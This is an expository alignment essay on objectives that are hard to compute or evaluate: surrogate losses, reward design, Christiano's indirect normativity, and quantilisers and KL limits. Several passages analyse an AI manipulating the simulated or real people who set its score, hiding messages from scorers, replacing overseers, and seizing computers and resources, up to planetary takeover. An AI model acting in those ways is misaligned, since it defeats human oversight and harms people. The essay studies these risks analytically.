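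Rescaling equalises how far two scores can rise, but a learner that improves in small steps responds to how quickly each one rises. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, the larger model answered 55.4% correctly before this training. After training with their method, it answered 53.1% correctly with the ordinary length reward and 57.7% with the conditional one. The share of responses over the length limit fell from 85.6% to 0.2% with the ordinary reward and to 12.3% with the conditional one. Unlike Armstrong's agent, these models were not uncertain about what people wanted, since the researchers wanted both correctness and brevity. But the experiment shows that an easy reward can crowd out a harder one with the same range and weight.

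Another approach is to change the weights during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the weight of each reward by (1 − r)^γ, where r is the average reward the model already achieves, as a fraction of that reward's range, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. With γ = 1, a length reward at 95% of its maximum keeps 5% of its weight, while a correctness reward at 40% keeps 60%. In one comparison, a model's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was 47.8% before training. Training with fixed weights on the two rewards lowered it to 33.2%, while training with adjusted weights raised it to 49.9%. Responses were about the same length after either kind of training.

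Wang and colleagues point out that training may not be able to raise a score to the top of its scale. If the model can't solve 40% of the problems, its correctness will never pass 60%, and the method will keep giving correctness at least 40% of its original weight, even when little improvement is still possible. This is another form of the problem that the attainable maximum is unknown.

Rescaling can also discard information. A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that multiplying a function by a constant has the same effect on the agent's choices as changing its probability. In the example above, dividing the easy function by 10 is equivalent to keeping the original scores and cutting its probability from 40% to about 6%. The scores alone do not show whether this helps. It is a useful correction if the factor of ten was an accident of units, but if ten times as much really would be at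 stake were the easy function the right one, the agent has discarded information it needed.

Rescaling switches all the agent's effort to the hard function, which still has a 40% chance of being wrong, so the agent isn't hedging. For that reason Armstrong treats diminishing returns as a separate condition. If the robot's reward for a turn on a square falls slowly with the number of turns it has already spent there, it does best by returning to both squares again and again, whatever probabilities it assigns them. People's values seem to have diminishing returns, since few would think a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is as good as one with both. But the designer has to get the rate of decline roughly right, and another commenter noted that an error can bring back a milder version of the same problem.

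None of this helps if the true value is missing from the list of candidates or has a very low probability because it is complicated. Armstrong considers this the most important problem in the area. Hardness makes it worse than any other problem here, because designers leave a function off the list when they cannot write it down. In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that the model assumes an agent that can't learn any more about the true reward. An agent that can learn more should almost always gather information instead of committing to its current best guess.

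### Substitutes with a guarantee

However, a substitute objective does not always fail. In statistical classification, people routinely replace an intractable objective with an easy one and can prove when doing so is harmless.

Suppose a spam filter computes a number f(x) from the features x of an email, such as the words in it, and predicts spam if the number is positive. Let y be +1 if the email is spam and −1 if it isn't. The margin, m = y × f(x), is positive when the filter is right. The user wants as few errors as possible. If f has to be linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, finding the weights that make the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, as Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) recall in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*.

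Programmers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, an easier penalty that stands in for the count of errors. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), and the squared hinge loss is the square of that. Both are convex, so the average loss, plotted against the weights, is shaped like a bowl, and any local minimum is also a global minimum. An algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the minimum efficiently. The true objective is hard to optimise, but the proxy is easy, and the optimiser pushes it to its extreme. The reasoning behind the main objection implies that this arrangement should be dangerous.

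Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when it is safe to minimise a surrogate loss instead of the classification error. Suppose 70% of the emails with a certain set of features are spam. Calling them all spam gives an error rate of 0.3, and calling them all genuine gives 0.7, so the wrong choice raises the error rate by 0.4. Under the hinge loss, the best output for these emails is f = 1, with an average loss of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The best output that still predicts "genuine" is f = 0, with a loss of 1, so the wrong choice again adds 0.4. Under the squared hinge loss, the best output is f = 0.4, with an average loss of 0.84, and the best wrong output again has a loss of 1. The wrong choice now adds 0.16, which is 0.4 squared.

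A surrogate is *classification-calibrated* if the wrong prediction always costs extra in this way, whatever the proportion of spam, except when it is exactly half. A convex surrogate has this property if and only if it has a well-defined, negative slope at m = 0. Write R(f) for the filter's error rate and R* for the lowest error rate that any filter could achieve. Write Rφ(f) for its average surrogate loss and Rφ* for the lowest possible average surrogate loss. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is that for every function f and every distribution of emails,

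ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ*,

where ψ is a function that depends only on the surrogate. For an excess error of θ, ψ(θ) is θ under the hinge loss and θ² under the squared hinge loss. If the surrogate is calibrated, driving the surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum.

Suppose a learner stops when its average surrogate loss is 0.05 above the minimum. Its excess error is then at most 0.05 with the hinge loss, and at most √0.05, or about 0.22, with the squared hinge loss. If the best possible filter misjudges 10% of emails, the learner's error rate is at most 15% with the hinge loss and about 32% with the squared hinge loss. These are worst cases, and the theorem's bound is the tightest that can be derived from the surrogate loss alone. Bartlett and colleagues prove stronger bounds for data in which few emails are almost equally likely to be spam or not.

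Here more optimisation of the proxy tightens the guarantee on the true objective, which is the opposite of a Goodhart failure. The guarantee depends on details that a designer could easily get wrong, though. Bartlett and colleagues describe a loss equal to e^(−2m) when the margin m is zero or negative and e^(−m) when m is positive. It looks like a reasonable penalty for mistakes because it is convex and falls steadily as the margin grows, but its slope changes abruptly at zero. For a group of emails of which 40% are spam, the output that minimises this loss is exactly zero, the dividing line between the two predictions, so even perfect minimisation gives no reason to prefer the right answer.

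### When the learner's choices are limited

The theorem compares f with the best of all possible functions, and the guarantee of reaching the lowest error rate assumes that the learner can get close to them. Real learners choose from a restricted class. Ben-David and colleagues show how badly a linear rule can then perform. In their example, the data lie on a line, with 45% of the points at 0.01 and labelled positive, and 45% at −0.01 and labelled negative. Of the remaining 10%, half lie at −1 but are labelled positive, and half lie at +1 but are labelled negative. A rule that labels every point to the right of zero positive, and the rest negative, misclassifies only this last 10%.

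The learner now minimises the hinge loss over rules of the form f(x) = wx. For w between −1 and 100, the average loss is 1 + 0.091w, so lowering w lowers the loss. The minimum is 0.909, at w = −1, and adding a constant to the rule would not reduce it. A negative w reverses the predictions, so the learner misjudges 90% of the points. The hinge loss depends on distance as well as errors, so a few distant points outweigh many near the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues extend the result to every convex surrogate by moving the two large clusters closer together. The minimiser's error rate can come arbitrarily close to 100%, however few awkward points there are.

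The calibration guarantee would hold for an unrestricted learner, which could treat the four groups of points separately, but a restricted learner needs some other assumption. Suppose all the data lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, and some linear rule puts 90% of the points on the correct side, at least 0.5 from the boundary. Minimising the hinge loss over suitably limited weights then keeps the error below 30%, and no convex surrogate can guarantee an error below 15%.

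Minimising a surrogate may also work better on real data than in the worst case. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) considers data that a linear rule can separate with a modest gap, where each class is spread fairly evenly in all directions and has few extreme points. Surrogate minimisation then makes almost no errors on the correctly labelled data, even if an adversary has mislabelled a constant fraction of the examples. So a surrogate can work well even with a restricted class of rules, but a designer has to know something about the data to rely on it.

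### Rewards for limited agents

The classification results concern a learner that can fully optimise its substitute. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether an agent too limited to do well at the designer's own objective should have a different one. They distinguish the objective reward, which expresses the designer's goals, from the internal reward, which the agent tries to maximise.

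The first experiments by Sorg and colleagues use a simulated bird in a grid of three rows and three columns. Walls turn the rows into dead-end corridors, and a worm sits at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, another worm appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from some positions it needs to plan eight steps ahead to foresee reaching the worm. In those positions, a bird with a shorter horizon sees no reward and moves at random. Sorg and colleagues gave the bird an internal reward that also rewarded actions it had not taken recently from its current position, which made it explore systematically. At intermediate horizons this helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. With a horizon of eight or more, no internal reward could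 improve on the designer's own.

In the next experiment, the bird could plan without limit, but it could see a worm only when standing on it and could not keep track of which corridors it had already searched. With the designer's reward, it ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, while a bird moving at random would eat about 1,200. With the best internal reward, it ate about 14,900. An agent with memory and a proper model of the problem ate about 23,000. The best internal reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to trying neglected actions as to eating. It badly misstated what the designer wanted, yet the bird ate thousands of times as many worms with it as with the designer's own reward.

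Agents with other limits needed other rewards. In one grid, the bird could not tell where it was inside a dark room of two squares. With the designer's reward, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, expecting sometimes to come out on the other. With an internal reward that penalised visits to places where its predictions were poor, the bird took the long way round and ate worms at more than six times the rate, close to the best possible for an agent that avoided the room. The same reward worked well in a different grid, where a fan blew the bird off course. In a standard control task, a program swings a two-jointed arm until its tip crosses a line. At all but one of the settings tested, rewarding the height of the tip worked better than just penalising the time taken.

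Evolution may have made similar substitutions. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat natural selection as the designer and look for rewards that would lead to evolutionary success across a range of environments. Animals pursue food and avoid pain without calculating how many descendants each action will yield, which would be beyond them. This supports the earlier suggestion that people cope with intractable goals by relying on standards shaped over a very long time. But such standards can become poor guides when conditions change, as the taste for sugar did once sugar was no longer scarce.

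### What alignment lacks

In these experiments someone could measure the true value. People can label a sample of emails and count the filter's mistakes. Sorg and colleagues found their internal rewards by simulating agents with many different rewards and keeping the one under which the agent ate the most worms. In a follow-up, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh adjust the reward during the agent's lifetime, but they still judge the adjustments by the designer's goals. The conditional length reward worked because a computer could check answers to the mathematics problems. Nobody has a comparable measurement of whether an AI system's actions are good for people overall, so nobody can select a substitute by testing it this way.

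Alignment also has no counterpart to ψ. Engineers can estimate how often a learned reward disagrees with human judgements on a sample of responses, but no general theorem turns that rate into a useful limit on the harm from fully optimising the reward. In a LessWrong discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a commenter who had worked on the underlying mathematics said such limits are extremely hard to obtain, even for an agent that follows the best policy for an approximately correct reward.

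An agent's behaviour determines which cases its reward has to judge. The calibration theorem, however, assumes that the emails keep coming from the same distribution whatever filter the user installs. Spammers break that assumption when they rewrite their messages to get past the filter. Reinforcement learning breaks it without any adversary because, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* points out, optimising a policy against a learned reward shifts the distribution. A reward model may be right about 999 in 1,000 of the original system's responses but wrong about every response from the optimised system.

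A substitute also has to suit the agent's ability. Sorg and colleagues tuned the internal reward separately for each planning horizon, and the reward that helped a short-sighted bird would presumably lead a far-sighted one to try neglected actions when it could be eating. A developer therefore cannot assume that a reward that works well for one model will work for a more capable successor. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a substitute's advantage over the designer's own objective disappears as an agent approaches unlimited ability. The designer's objective would then work at least as well as any substitute, but nobody has been able to write down such an objective for human values.

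## Measures of value that are too costly to compute

We might be able to define human values without listing them, as the output of an idealised process of reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned the idea into an exact mathematical goal. The process he chose is too long for any physical computer to run, so his measure is hard to evaluate as well as to maximise.

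### A score that depends on a very long deliberation

The definition starts by specifying a person. Suppose researchers seat a volunteer in a closed room and record everything the volunteer perceives and does there. The simplest program that fits this record then serves as a simulation of the volunteer. Nobody has to find the program, because the record determines which one it is.

Next, the definition places the simulated person in an imaginary room with a computer far faster than physics allows. The person can spend millions of years thinking about what is good, with help from copies of themselves or anything else they manage to program. At the end they enter a number, the utility U, which the AI system's goal is to maximise.

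The AI system can affect U even though U is the output of a fixed program, which always produces the same number. The simulated person can use the imaginary computer to model the real world, find out what the system does there and choose the number accordingly. The number then depends on the system's decision, much as what a perfect forecaster has already written about an exam result depends on whether the student decides to revise.

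Someone could write all this down as a program that would print U if it ran long enough. U is therefore computable in principle, unlike the ideal agent AIXI, but nobody could ever compute it in practice.

Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to disaster if a system pursued it without restrictions. He said nobody would want to run an AI with this goal, but a precise goal at least allows precise objections. He left the philosophy to a simulated person because people under threat of catastrophe should focus on surviving. One early reader found this superficial and thought people should solve the problem themselves instead of handing it to imaginary simulations. Another asked how clever the simulated person has to be. A village fool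 would presumably fail, and it is hard to be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed.

### Acting without knowing the score

If a system can't compute U for any option, it may seem to have no way of choosing. Christiano's answer is that it should maximise the expected value of U, given its uncertainty about what the deliberation would conclude. For each action a, the system estimates

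E[U | a] = Σ u × P(U = u | a),

where the sum runs over the possible scores u, and it takes the action with the highest total. It never has to run the program.

People can make sensible decisions that depend on calculations they haven't done. Nobody knows the 10³⁰th digit of pi, but a bet that pays 20 to 1 if the digit is 7 is worth taking, because the chance is about one in ten. This is usually called *logical uncertainty*. The answer is already fixed, and only a lack of computing power prevents anyone from knowing it.

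Some features of the deliberation are easy to guess. The simulated person resembles real people, so the system could learn about the likely conclusion by watching people or asking them. It could be nearly certain, for instance, that the conclusion would not favour killing everyone. Christiano hoped that if people can reason about the output of the process, a system as intelligent as people can too. His *Indirect decision theory* gives a simpler version, in which U is his own judgement after idealised reflection and the system again maximises the expected value of U. He is unsure whether judging actions instead of whole worlds would be enough.

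Suppose the deliberation would value one of two plans at 1 and the other at 0, and the system thinks each plan is equally likely to be the good one. Carrying out either plan immediately has an expected value of 0.5. Now suppose that using a tenth of its resources to protect people while they think the question over would raise the system's chance of choosing correctly to 90%. If value is proportional to the resources left for the plan, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So a system that can't evaluate its goal may still have good reason to keep people safe, keep its options open and ask questions, which is how Christiano wanted it to behave.

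Christiano saw two ways this could go wrong. The system might be unable to work out where its utility function came from, in which case it would learn nothing about U from watching people. Or it might decide that its world is probably a simulation whose makers have perverse motives, and draw strange conclusions about U from what it sees. He expected a proper theory of decision-making to avoid both problems, but said it needed more thought.

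### Whether anyone could build a system with such a goal

In a later exchange with Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy argued that a feasible utility function has to belong to a restricted class. Every function has a best efficient predictor, a program whose estimates are as good as any efficient program could make. But in general that predictor needs extra information built into it, which can take as much computation to produce as the function itself. The main obstacle is then that, although the agent could exist, nobody would have enough computing power to build it.

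Kosoy thought that functions she called *generatable* were an important exception. A function f is generatable if an efficient procedure can produce random pairs (x, y) in which y equals f(x) on average. For example, let f(x) be the smaller prime factor of x. Finding it for a very large x may be infeasible, but anyone can choose two large primes, multiply them and record the product with the smaller prime. A learner can therefore train on any number of correct examples, even if nobody can factor a product that someone else has chosen.

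Christiano replied that being able to predict U is not enough to train a system to maximise it. The best efficient predictor may be inaccurate, and a system trained on its predictions could learn to produce options that the predictor overrates. Kosoy agreed and proposed the stronger condition that an efficient procedure must be able to set up a situation, wait for the system's action and then give that action a score that is right on average. For example, an examiner who seals a coin in an envelope can mark any guess about which side is up, although nobody else can.

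Christiano accepted that such a procedure would be enough to train a system, but doubted that one exists for human values. His example was steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Suppose the principal strongly objects to outputs that contain hidden messages. Some systems will predictably produce them and so deserve a low score, but nobody can tell these outputs from random ones. Even a complete description of what the principal dislikes doesn't help anyone score a given output.

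Christiano admitted that the example is not entirely satisfying, because hiding a message is harder than producing a random one. A system under no pressure to hide anything would probably produce the random one. He wanted a case in which the bad output was easier to produce. An example from his work on informed oversight came closer, but the gap in difficulty there was much smaller. Even so, the steganography case shows that a measure that is hard to evaluate can make a loophole harder to detect without making it harder to use.

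They also disagreed about what training would require. Kosoy proposed inferring a person's utility function directly, by finding the one that the person could most reasonably be described as pursuing intelligently. Designers could train a system to do this on simulated agents with known preferences, then apply it to people. Christiano objected that the simulated agents would have to be as sophisticated as people, and that anyone who could build them would already have the powerful AI whose alignment was in question. Kosoy answered that they need only be as complex as the system's own mental model of people. Christiano thought this was not enough, because a system can tell that people solve Sudoku puzzles without being able to solve one as a person would. It would therefore notice that the simulated agents were not like people. His objection seems right, because recognising an ability is often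 much easier than reproducing it.

Christiano also doubted that a person's behaviour contains a single utility function. People's preferences change over time and conflict with one another, and a person may be more like a committee than an ideal agent. If someone infers the wrong values from behaviour, nothing in the behaviour will show the mistake. Kosoy replied that people who correct their own biases treat them as mistakes about some real preference. She argued that thousands of scientists who studied an alien species for generations would probably come to understand its values, so a machine could do the same for ours. Christiano preferred to let the deliberation run until people's views had settled, which requires no prior theory of what they want.

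The most important disagreement for safety was about what an agent can do with a goal that is beyond its ability to predict. Christiano pointed out that people who devote themselves to abstract goals still defend themselves and acquire resources as well as anyone else. Kosoy answered that people can pursue only special kinds of abstract goals. For example, people's intuition about mathematical statements comes from experience with proofs, and is poor for statements with no short proof or refutation.

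Christiano conceded that nobody could build the best efficient predictor for a very elaborate deliberation. But he thought that a system could still do its best to maximise the result, and that this would be good enough. In his view, near-optimal performance matters only for shorter-term instrumental tasks such as gathering resources, which are useful for many goals and give the system much clearer feedback. If he is right, a system with an intractable goal could still be very good at acquiring power.

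Kosoy's position gives more support to the idea that computational hardness protects people. She noted that a utility function might belong to a suitable complexity class in theory and still be intractable in practice, because complexity classes ignore constant overheads, however large. An agent with such a goal could in principle improve itself without limit, but would take infeasibly long to become useful. This delay would protect people from that particular agent, but it would also make the agent worthless to its developers, who would presumably give the next one an easier goal.

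### Influence over the people who set the score

When Christiano posted his proposal, a LessWrong commenter worried that the AI system might steer the simulated person towards a definition of value that is easy to maximise. The system can't send messages into the imaginary room, but a person deciding what to write there would want to know how the system would respond, and might simulate it to find out. A system that foresaw this could choose its behaviour to influence the person's answer, and it would do best if that answer gave it the maximum score for doing very little. The commenter thought this a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

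Another participant replied that the program should take no input from the AI system and should not simulate it. Christiano thought this was right only for the early stages. He argued that the simulated people would have to consider the AI system once they were powerful enough to do so safely, because their answer controls the system only if the answer depends on what the system does. The commenter accepted this, but the danger remains if the simulated people misjudge when they are ready. *An argument against indirect normativity* raises a further objection, which Christiano reportedly agreed was serious. The details were deliberately left out of the post, but several replies connect the objection with blackmail, which could also influence what the simulated people decide.

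A person's answer can be easy to influence even when it is infeasible to compute. For example, someone can persuade a friend to choose a particular restaurant without simulating the friend's brain.

Christiano later revised the proposal, and a new version appeared in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report truthfully what it knows. He revised it mainly because a system able to acquire power might not be able to reason about the original definition. A lesser reason was that the definition relies on imaginary people in circumstances very unlike ours, who might reach bad conclusions or just different ones.

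The new version relies on people living in the real world, whom the AI system protects while they decide. Present-day people pass the decision to slightly later versions of themselves, who do the same, until it reaches people wise enough to judge. To estimate the result, the system has to make simple predictions about what people will say, along with predictions about the future that any power-seeking system would have to make anyway. Christiano treated the difficulty of evaluating the original goal as a defect to remove, since a system that can't work out which actions serve its goal can't be relied on to take them.

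Moving the deliberation into the real world gives the AI system direct access to the people who set its score. In another version, Christiano dealt with this by asking people at short intervals how much of their value they have lost by becoming who they now are. The utility is the final score multiplied by the fraction kept in each interval:

U = S × (1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × … × (1 − lₙ),

where S is the final score and each l is a loss between 0 and 1. If the system replaces someone with a compliant robot, one of the losses is 1 and the whole product is 0, however high the final score. With a sum, many good hours could outweigh the bad one. The product is also severe on small losses, since losing 0.1% an hour leaves only 37% after 1,000 hours. Christiano expected most losses to be far smaller than that, but acknowledged many problems with this way of combining the numbers.

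The formula works only if people notice the tampering. To do so, they need help from something that understands as much about the situation as the AI system does, and Christiano regarded providing this help as the core of the safety problem. A commenter on the report argued that the chain may lead to people in a very unlikely future, and that a system can become powerful without learning to predict such people. Christiano hoped to use only people very similar to those who will exist. He also worried that people in a possible future might approve of that future because it is theirs, and so report that all was well even if the system had failed to secure the resources they needed.

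### Simpler accounts of value

A designer might try to avoid these problems by choosing an established ethical theory instead of an imaginary deliberation. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2024) examined how much computation such theories require. He uses a salad bar as an illustration. A hurried customer rates each ingredient from −10 to +10 and takes those with high ratings, which is quick even when there are many ingredients. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each score above 9 and taste horrible together. To be sure of finding the best salad, the customer has to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, and considering one per second would take 34 years.

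The quick method fails in the way the previous objection to hard objectives predicts. The customer can't optimise the salad as a whole, so he optimises a sum of separate ratings and ends up with a salad worth −10.

Moral choices can interact in the same way. Stenseke examines the computational demands of three ethical theories. Consequentialism judges actions by their results, so an agent has to compare combinations of actions and work out their probable effects in a changing world that nobody can fully observe. Deontology judges actions by rules and duties, which reduces some of this work, but general rules still need interpreting, and applying them can require logical reasoning that no algorithm can always complete. Virtue ethics concerns good character, and a virtuous agent has to learn from experience, which can also be intractable. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are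 impossible", because most of the problems these theories pose are intractable, particularly if the agent must meet a theory's ideal exactly.

This is convincing as a claim about perfection, but, as with human happiness, the hardness of the exact problem is a poor guide to how much good or harm an imperfect machine can do. Stenseke himself stresses the trade-off between making the best decision and making one in time. The results mean that a designer who switches from outcomes to rules or virtues will not generally get an ideal that a system can compute. The system's safety will therefore depend on which approximation it uses.

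People could instead tell the system what they value, item by item. The AI researcher Aran Nayebi has studied how much communication this requires, and summarises his results in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*. In his model, N agents, who may be people or AI systems, exchange messages about M objectives, such as honesty or harmlessness, until their expectations about every objective are close together with high probability. Nayebi proved that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to M and to the square of N. Doubling the number of objectives therefore doubles this minimum, while doubling the number of agents quadruples it. He considers the growth with the number of agents less of a problem, because AI systems needn't agree with each other as long as they agree with us.

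This is a limit on communication, so a faster computer would not help. It holds even if every agent is perfectly rational, fully cooperative and has unlimited computing power. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the minimum amount of communication also grows in proportion to D, the number of different situations that the objectives might depend on. D can be enormous, since just 50 yes-or-no features give 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, possible situations.

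Nayebi has a separate result for agents with limited computing power, which learn about situations by sampling them. It counts the agents' calls to a sampling procedure, which can grow exponentially with D if rare events matter. In one of his examples, the resources needed exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe. He infers that every reward function can be exploited in some situation, because nobody can check all the rare cases. This gives a reason to expect that unchecked cases exist but, as with other worst-case results, does not show that a particular system will find one.

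A short definition can point to a whole person's values without listing any of them, which is why indirect normativity looks like a way round the communication limit. But the information about those values must still be in the original recording of the volunteer, or the system must get it later by observing people. Christiano's definition is easy to state but impossible to compute in practice, whereas an explicit list of values would be easier to consult but might take far too long to communicate.

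Nayebi suggests giving up on conveying all human values and aiming for a small set of safety properties. His system has five scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving its off switch, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. It may never sacrifice a higher score for a lower one. A commenter objected that such an agent would in practice attend only to the first score, because it could never be certain that an action had no effect on that score. Nayebi replied that the four safety scores depend only on the current step, so the agent does not have to predict distant consequences for them. The commenter agreed that this worked in theory, but thought it would be hard to build a real system that considers only the current step for safety and still plans ahead for its task.

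### Resources remain easy to value

A system that can't evaluate its goal may still be able to work out that money, computers and political influence would help. In the example of the two plans, the expected value was 0.81 after the system protected people while they thought. If it could also take control of other people's computers and use them to predict the deliberation, its chance of choosing correctly might rise from 90% to 91%, which would raise the expected value to 0.819. If it could instead double the resources available for the plan, the expected value would double to 1.62.

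The larger gain comes from more resources to carry out the plan, and an agent with an easy goal could have the same incentive. The smaller gain exists only because the agent doesn't know what its goal requires. An intractable goal therefore gives the agent another reason to seize resources without removing the usual one. A commenter on Christiano's original proposal similarly warned that the system "might eat the universe" to calculate what the simulated person would say.

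The extra motive may be weak, since more computing power helps little with an exponential problem. But a small gain is enough to motivate an agent that sees no downside to seizing it. The motive would vanish only if the system expected never to learn anything about U and had no idea which actions would raise it. It would then be indifferent between taking over the world and doing nothing. Such a system would be useless, and it could still cause harm because it would have no reason to avoid it.

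The best-known illustration is an AI designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis. *Instrumental convergence* credits Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, with suggesting that such an AI might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a version in which the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Bostrom used a similar example in his 2014 book on superintelligence. The goal sounds harmless and has nothing to do with people. The harm comes from its difficulty, because an AI with an easy theorem to prove would have little use for a bigger computer.

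The thought experiment about dismantling the solar system to find a proof concerns an agent that cares about nothing except the answer. It doesn't predict that every attempt will end in catastrophe. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026. Finding it didn't require dismantling the solar system, and Alpöge could stop whenever he liked.

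The way mathematicians checked the proof shows why stopping might be harder for such an agent. Alpöge had written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had accepted the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two of these programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who wrote the report, declared full confidence and stopped. An agent that wanted only to maximise the probability of being right could always run another check on another computer, because some tiny chance of error would remain.

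A proof may be hard to find, but a computer can check it once someone has found it. No comparable check exists for a system's guess about what the simulated person in Christiano's proposal would conclude after a million years of thought, so the system's uncertainty could remain large however long it worked.

Christiano's proposal contains a restraint that the Riemann example lacks. The people who set the score can take account of how the system behaved, and they would presumably give a terrible score to one that killed people for their computers. The system can foresee this without running the deliberation. But Christiano also wanted the system to gain flexible influence on people's behalf, so that it could act on their conclusions once they reached them. The proposal therefore depends on whether the system can tell acceptable ways of gaining influence from unacceptable ones. To do that,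 it must understand what the definition of U refers to, and a system that misunderstands the definition may be just as good at gathering resources as one that understands it.

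## The case for limiting the optimiser rather than the objective

A designer who doubts that any objective is safe to maximise can limit the optimisation instead. The system still uses an imperfect proxy, but the designer decides in advance how far the system's behaviour may move from behaviour people already find tolerable. Supporters of this approach don't want safety to depend on whether optimising the proxy is NP-hard.

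### A ceiling on rare actions

The simplest version is the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer starts with a default distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the system's place, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. The system ranks these actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks towards zero it behaves more like a maximiser.

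MIRI's example is a system told to make money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores whether it causes a crash. Suppose human traders would choose a crash-causing plan once in 100,000 times, and that these plans are the most profitable of all. A maximiser is certain to choose one. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks from the most profitable 1% of the traders' distribution of plans. Crash-causing plans make up a thousandth of that 1%, so the risk of a crash is 1 in 1,000. The risk would be lower if some of these plans were not profitable enough to be in the top 1%.

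The general argument is short. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the default, and P(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q, so P(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. For any measure of harm c(a) that is never negative,

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

Expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the default, so the limit is ten times the default harm for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01.

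A quantiliser can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the default does, whatever proxy it uses to rank actions. The guarantee therefore holds whether the proxy is easy or hard to maximise, however much computing power the system has, and even if the system ranks actions by some easier substitute.

Taylor also proved that no other policy offers a better guarantee for the same proxy score, and *When to use quantilization* explains why. Suppose a policy makes one action 500 times as likely as the default does. If all the harm lies in that action, expected harm is also 500 times as high. A designer who will tolerate at most 100 times the default's expected harm must therefore make no action more than 100 times as likely. The system then gets the highest average score by making the best-scoring actions as likely as that limit allows, which is what a quantiliser does.

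A quantiliser also doesn't need to find the best action, because it can draw samples from the default and score them. Taking the best of 100 samples obeys the same ceiling, since the system can't choose an action it hasn't drawn. For sequences of decisions, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a standard planning model with finitely many situations, where what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. In that model at least, limiting the search isn't much harder than ordinary optimisation.

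### Where the ceiling fails

To choose q, a designer needs some idea of what the proxy leaves out. *When to use quantilization* splits an action's true value into the explicit reward the designer wrote down and an implicit reward the designer left out. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages −k under the default, a quantiliser's expected true value is at least the average explicit reward of the top fraction q, minus k/q.

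For example, suppose explicit rewards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that the top fraction q averages 1 + ln(1/q), and k is 0.01. Imitating the default gives a guarantee of 0.99. With q = 0.01, the guarantee is 5.6 − 1 = 4.6, the highest for any q. With q = 0.001, the explicit reward rises to 7.9, but the hidden loss could be as large as 10, so the guarantee falls to −2.1. The designer can estimate k from the default's record before running any optimiser.

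The calculation no longer holds if actions can also have large hidden benefits. Suppose a health ministry's ordinary decisions occasionally stop an epidemic and occasionally start one, and these effects nearly cancel out on average. A quantiliser whose proxy ignores epidemics might discard the decisions that stop them and keep the ones that start them. If hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers this the right model for a fully autonomous system, because the consequences of its actions could spread indefinitely. It leaves open whether the loss-only model fits some narrower tasks. If hidden losses are limited and hidden gains are not, a quantiliser may be needlessly cautious, and maximising the proxy can be better.

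Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose that stealing from a company takes five steps, and that an honest employee takes each step one time in 100, for innocent reasons. If the steps are independent, the employee takes all five once in 10 billion times. A system that quantilises each step separately, with q = 0.01 and a proxy that favours those steps, takes all five with certainty. If it quantilises over whole plans instead, the probability of theft is at most 1 in 100 million. But it then selects from the best 1% of plans, rather than the best 1% of actions at every step, so it also improves less on the employee's honest work.

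### A penalty for moving away

The KL penalty used in training language models is a softer limit than a quantiliser's ceiling. Let P₀ be the default and U(a) the proxy score of action a. The system maximises λ times its average proxy score, minus the KL divergence of its behaviour P from P₀, so a larger λ means more optimisation pressure. The best policy is

P(a) = P₀(a) × exp(λU(a)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute the formula into the objective. For any policy, the objective equals ln Z minus that policy's divergence from this one, and a divergence is zero when two policies match and positive otherwise.

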